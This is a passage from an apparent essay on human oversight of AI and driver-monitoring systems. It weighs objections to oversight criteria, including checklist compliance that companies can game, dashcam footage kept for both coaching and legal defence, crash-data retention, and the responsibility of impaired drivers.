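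Many of the unknowns in the table concern routine review, access to data and liability. Companies could fill in most of these from their own files. A regulator applying the criteria could start by asking for this information, which would cost much less than a new experiment.

### Objections to the criteria

A company could meet most of the criteria on paper by planting obvious errors, warning reviewers before a test, or logging coaching sessions in which nobody watched a video. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar problem with the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained, without learning whether the overseer would notice an error. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement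 in hindsight as the best possible one.

Testing overseers directly is more convincing, but Langer and colleagues point out that it takes expertise and money, and that the results may not carry over to other workplaces. They suggest combining the two methods, with direct tests where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. The eight criteria could be applied in the same way. A small firm might check most of them through documents and interviews, and run seeded error tests only on systems that could do serious harm. To make cheating harder, someone outside the firm could choose the errors, and the firm could commit in advance to what it would change if overseers caught too few of them.

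Another objection is that one tool can serve both purposes. Heavy Duty Trucking advises fleets to save short clips "for coaching or legal defense", and Transport Topics' *Transparency, Privacy Features Help Boost Camera Acceptance* reports that fleets use video both to prevent crashes and to clear drivers of blame. The criteria therefore apply to how a company uses a tool, not to the tool alone.

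Using one record for both purposes creates a conflict over what to keep. Deleting footage protects drivers' privacy and may make them more cooperative, but it can leave victims without evidence after a crash. The NTSB wants federal requirements for recording crash data from partial automation. One compromise would be to keep a short record of what the car and driver did in every crash, but prevent managers from using footage of near misses for discipline unless the driver was reckless. Drivers would still have some reason to fear the camera, because people may disagree about what counts as reckless.

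The strongest reason to value blame for its own sake is that some people deserve it. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired, probably using a phone, and driving 27 mph over the speed limit. The families of the two people who died have an interest in holding the driver responsible, even if doing so never prevents another crash. Chiodo and colleagues oppose scapegoating overseers but make an exception for people who were malicious or seriously negligent.

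Sterz and colleagues make self-control one of their conditions for moral responsibility, and they give being under the influence of substances as an example of lacking it. Taken literally, this might excuse an impaired driver at the moment of the crash. The sensible reply is that the driver was responsible for the earlier decision to drive. Their theory also allows several parties to be responsible for the same risk, so blaming the driver does not excuse Ford for a camera that could not recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight.

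Oversight that assigns blame can be worth having if its record is complete enough to show who had control. A hospital might keep signed records so that patients can find out who made a decision about their care, and patients would be right to value that. But the hospital should not count the signatures as protection against an AI tool's wrong diagnoses until it has measured how many of those errors its doctors catch.
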